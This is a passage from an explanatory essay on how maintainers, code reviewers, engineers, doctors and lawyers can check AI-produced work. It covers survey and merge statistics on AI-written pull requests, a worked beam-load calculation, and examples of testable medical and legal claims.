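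The Photosort test proves that a photo can disappear, but not that the fault is "critical". An attacker could perhaps exploit it by emailing the user a photo, but would have to guess the title of an existing one, such as "Beach", and the user would have to save the new photo in the same folder and then run the program. The maintainer may reasonably treat the fault as urgent because people are losing photos, and still reject the claim about attackers.

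A report can help with this judgement by listing the conditions for harm, which are often easier to check than a severity rating. Stenberg lists several conditions for the serious flaw that the team confirmed within hours. The victim has to upload a file of about 135 kilobytes to a malicious server, and the attacker has to know what kind of system curl is running on and how it arranges its memory. The team rated the flaw high but not critical because meeting all the conditions at once is extremely difficult. An AI system that can't judge how common such conditions are should list them and leave the rating to the maintainer.

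### How do reviewers treat AI-written code?

Maintainers also receive pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience about pull requests written largely by AI. Two-thirds (66.5%) wanted the project's automated tests to pass before they began a review, and 56.9% wanted a clear description. When asked what made them postpone or skip a review, 64.9% chose a vague AI-written description, 51.0% chose a very large change not split into parts, and 51.0% chose missing tests.

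Reviewers often wanted more evidence than passing tests. For a change meant to tidy code without altering what the program does, 52.3% of respondents would probably accept a human's version without further explanation once the tests had passed, but only 19.7% would accept an AI's. Existing tests cover only the behaviour people thought to test, so they may miss a side effect. In written comments, some reviewers asked for a test that fails before the change and passes after it. Others wanted evidence suited to the risk, such as speed measurements or a plan for undoing the change.

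The difference between human and AI changes is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Rahman and colleagues point out that the question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation. People may also behave differently from how they answer a survey. Butler and colleagues gave Microsoft engineers identical code and found that a note saying its author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings. The two results are compatible if reviewers mainly object to code that no person understands or will maintain, because the Microsoft note described a human author.

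*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 actual pull requests by five AI coding agents, programs that write and submit code changes largely on their own, and found large differences between the agents.

| Agent | Merged | Median time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 0.02 hours |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 0.90 hours |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 1.95 hours |
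| Devin | 53.8% | 8.91 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 13.0 hours |

Codex used more headings and lists in its descriptions than the others, and the researchers found that better-structured pull requests received faster responses. But Codex also made smaller changes, which are easier to review, so the headings may not explain the faster responses. A median of 0.02 hours is 72 seconds, too short for anyone to review much code. Developers had probably requested many of these changes themselves and already decided to accept them.

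The size of a change itself seems to matter. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which reviewers merged larger AI changes less often, and in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the request, duplicates, and failed builds or tests. A merged change may not have been good when it was submitted. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 45.1% of the merged changes in a sample of 567 Claude Code pull requests had needed further changes. Researchers who inspected 717 AI pull requests by hand for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) likewise concluded that the outcome alone is a poor measure of an agent's work.

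The effort of reviewing a pull request is harder to predict than whether it will be accepted. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues predicted acceptance well from information available when a pull request opened, including the length and layout of its text. The same information explained little of the variation in the number of comments or the time to a merge. They suggest that reviewers' availability and each team's habits matter more.

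Review of AI-written code has become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of AI pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% for human ones. AI changes were still merged sooner than human ones in every month of the study. Rahman and colleagues cite a finding that seems to conflict with this, that AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. Both can be true if many small AI changes pass quickly while those that prompt discussion take longer.

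Reviewers seem to be least careful with tests, perhaps because tests don't change the program itself and so look harmless. In projects that merged some changes unreviewed, 69% of AI pull requests that added tests were merged without review, compared with 25% of those that fixed bugs. If nobody reads an AI-written test, a later reviewer may treat its result as independent evidence when it only repeats the AI's assumptions.

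### Recalculating a beam

A structural engineer can often check a design by repeating the calculation, but can't test it by constructing the building first. A licensed engineer approves a drawing by putting their seal on it. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers forbids members from signing plans on subjects in which they lack competence, or plans prepared outside their direction and control. Reading a client's AI-made design and finding it plausible would not meet that standard.

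To reuse even another engineer's sealed documents under their own seal, an engineer in Florida must be able to show that they have recreated the work, including calculations and site visits. A handover document therefore can't replace the recalculation, but it can make it faster and show the engineer which facts to check on site.

Suppose a homeowner wants to remove a wall, and a chatbot proposes a beam to carry the floor above. An engineer could check the invented entries below, but not a bare statement that "the beam is adequate."

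| Entry | How the engineer can check it |
|---|---|
| Distance between the supports: 4.0 m | Measure it |
| Width of floor resting on the beam: 3.0 m | Measure it and see which way the floor joists run |
| Weight of the floor: 0.5 kN/m² | Open up a small area and look at the construction |
| People and furniture: 1.5 kN/m² | Compare it with the cited clause of the building code |
| Assumption: the wall supports nothing but this floor | Inspect the floors and roof above |

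A kilonewton (kN) is a unit of force, roughly the weight of 100 kilograms. The load on each metre of beam is (0.5 + 1.5) × 3.0 = 6.0 kN. For a beam that rests on a support at each end and carries an even load, the greatest bending moment, a measure of how strongly the load bends the beam, is

M = wL² / 8 = 6.0 × 4.0² / 8 = 12 kN·m

where w is the load per metre and L is the distance between the supports. The engineer can do this sum in a minute, then add the safety factors that the code requires and check the beam's strength, how far it sags and what holds up its ends.

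The document should include units and code clauses because a number means little without them. American codes often give loads in pounds per square foot, and 40 pounds per square foot is about 1.9 kN/m². An engineer who saw "40" with no units and assumed kN/m² would overestimate the load by a factor of about 21. The document should also name the code's edition, since a later edition may have changed the figure.

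Correct arithmetic can still give a dangerous answer if an assumption is wrong. If the wall also carries part of the roof, which adds 4 kN per metre, the moment is 10 × 4.0² / 8 = 20 kN·m, and the chatbot's figure of 12 kN·m is 40% too low. An engineer who repeated the calculation with the same inputs would get the same figure, so the assumption about the wall should be as prominent as the result. The AI's result can go on a second page, like the possible diagnoses in a medical document.

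The trials with doctors can't show whether this layout would help structural engineers catch more errors. The case for the layout is based on the profession's rules and on what the calculation requires, which is weaker support than a trial would give.

### Which medical and legal claims can an expert test?

Some medical and legal claims are almost as easy to test as a software bug, while others allow no test at all.

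| Claim | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "His blood pressure falls when he stands up." | Measure it lying down and then standing | Whether this caused his dizziness |
| "Ramipril is causing his cough." | The doctor changes the medicine and waits to see whether the cough stops | Whether it would have stopped anyway |
| "She has missed the deadline to file a charge." | Count the days from the date on the dismissal letter | Whether an exception applies |
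| "The surgery will relieve his pain." | None beforehand | |
| "A court will find that her employer retaliated." | None beforehand | |

The legal deadline is the example most like the beam, because anyone with the right inputs can repeat the calculation. If the sales manager learned of her dismissal on 6 May 2026, a 180-day limit ended on 2 November, while a 300-day limit runs until 2 March 2027. The document should give the date, the letter it came from and the rule, so that her lawyer can recount the days. As with the beam, the lawyer also has to check the assumption behind the calculation, such as which state's limit applies.

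Changing the medicine is like the maintainer's test before and after a repair, but much weaker. A maintainer can run both versions of a program many times under identical conditions, whereas a patient's body changes between the two observations, and a cough from a cold may clear up in the same weeks. The doctor also has to consider the patient's blood pressure before changing the medicine. Other medical tests, such as a biopsy, can cause harm, so being able to test a claim is not always a reason to test it.

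People can also read too much into a correct medical test result, as happened with curl's severity ratings. A scan may show a slipped disc beyond doubt, but many people with a slipped disc have no pain.

The AI can list the facts a claim depends on even when nobody can test the claim in advance. The sales manager can't test whether a court would find retaliation, but her lawyer can check emails to see whether she complained before her employer decided to dismiss her, and whether the manager who made that decision knew about the complaint.
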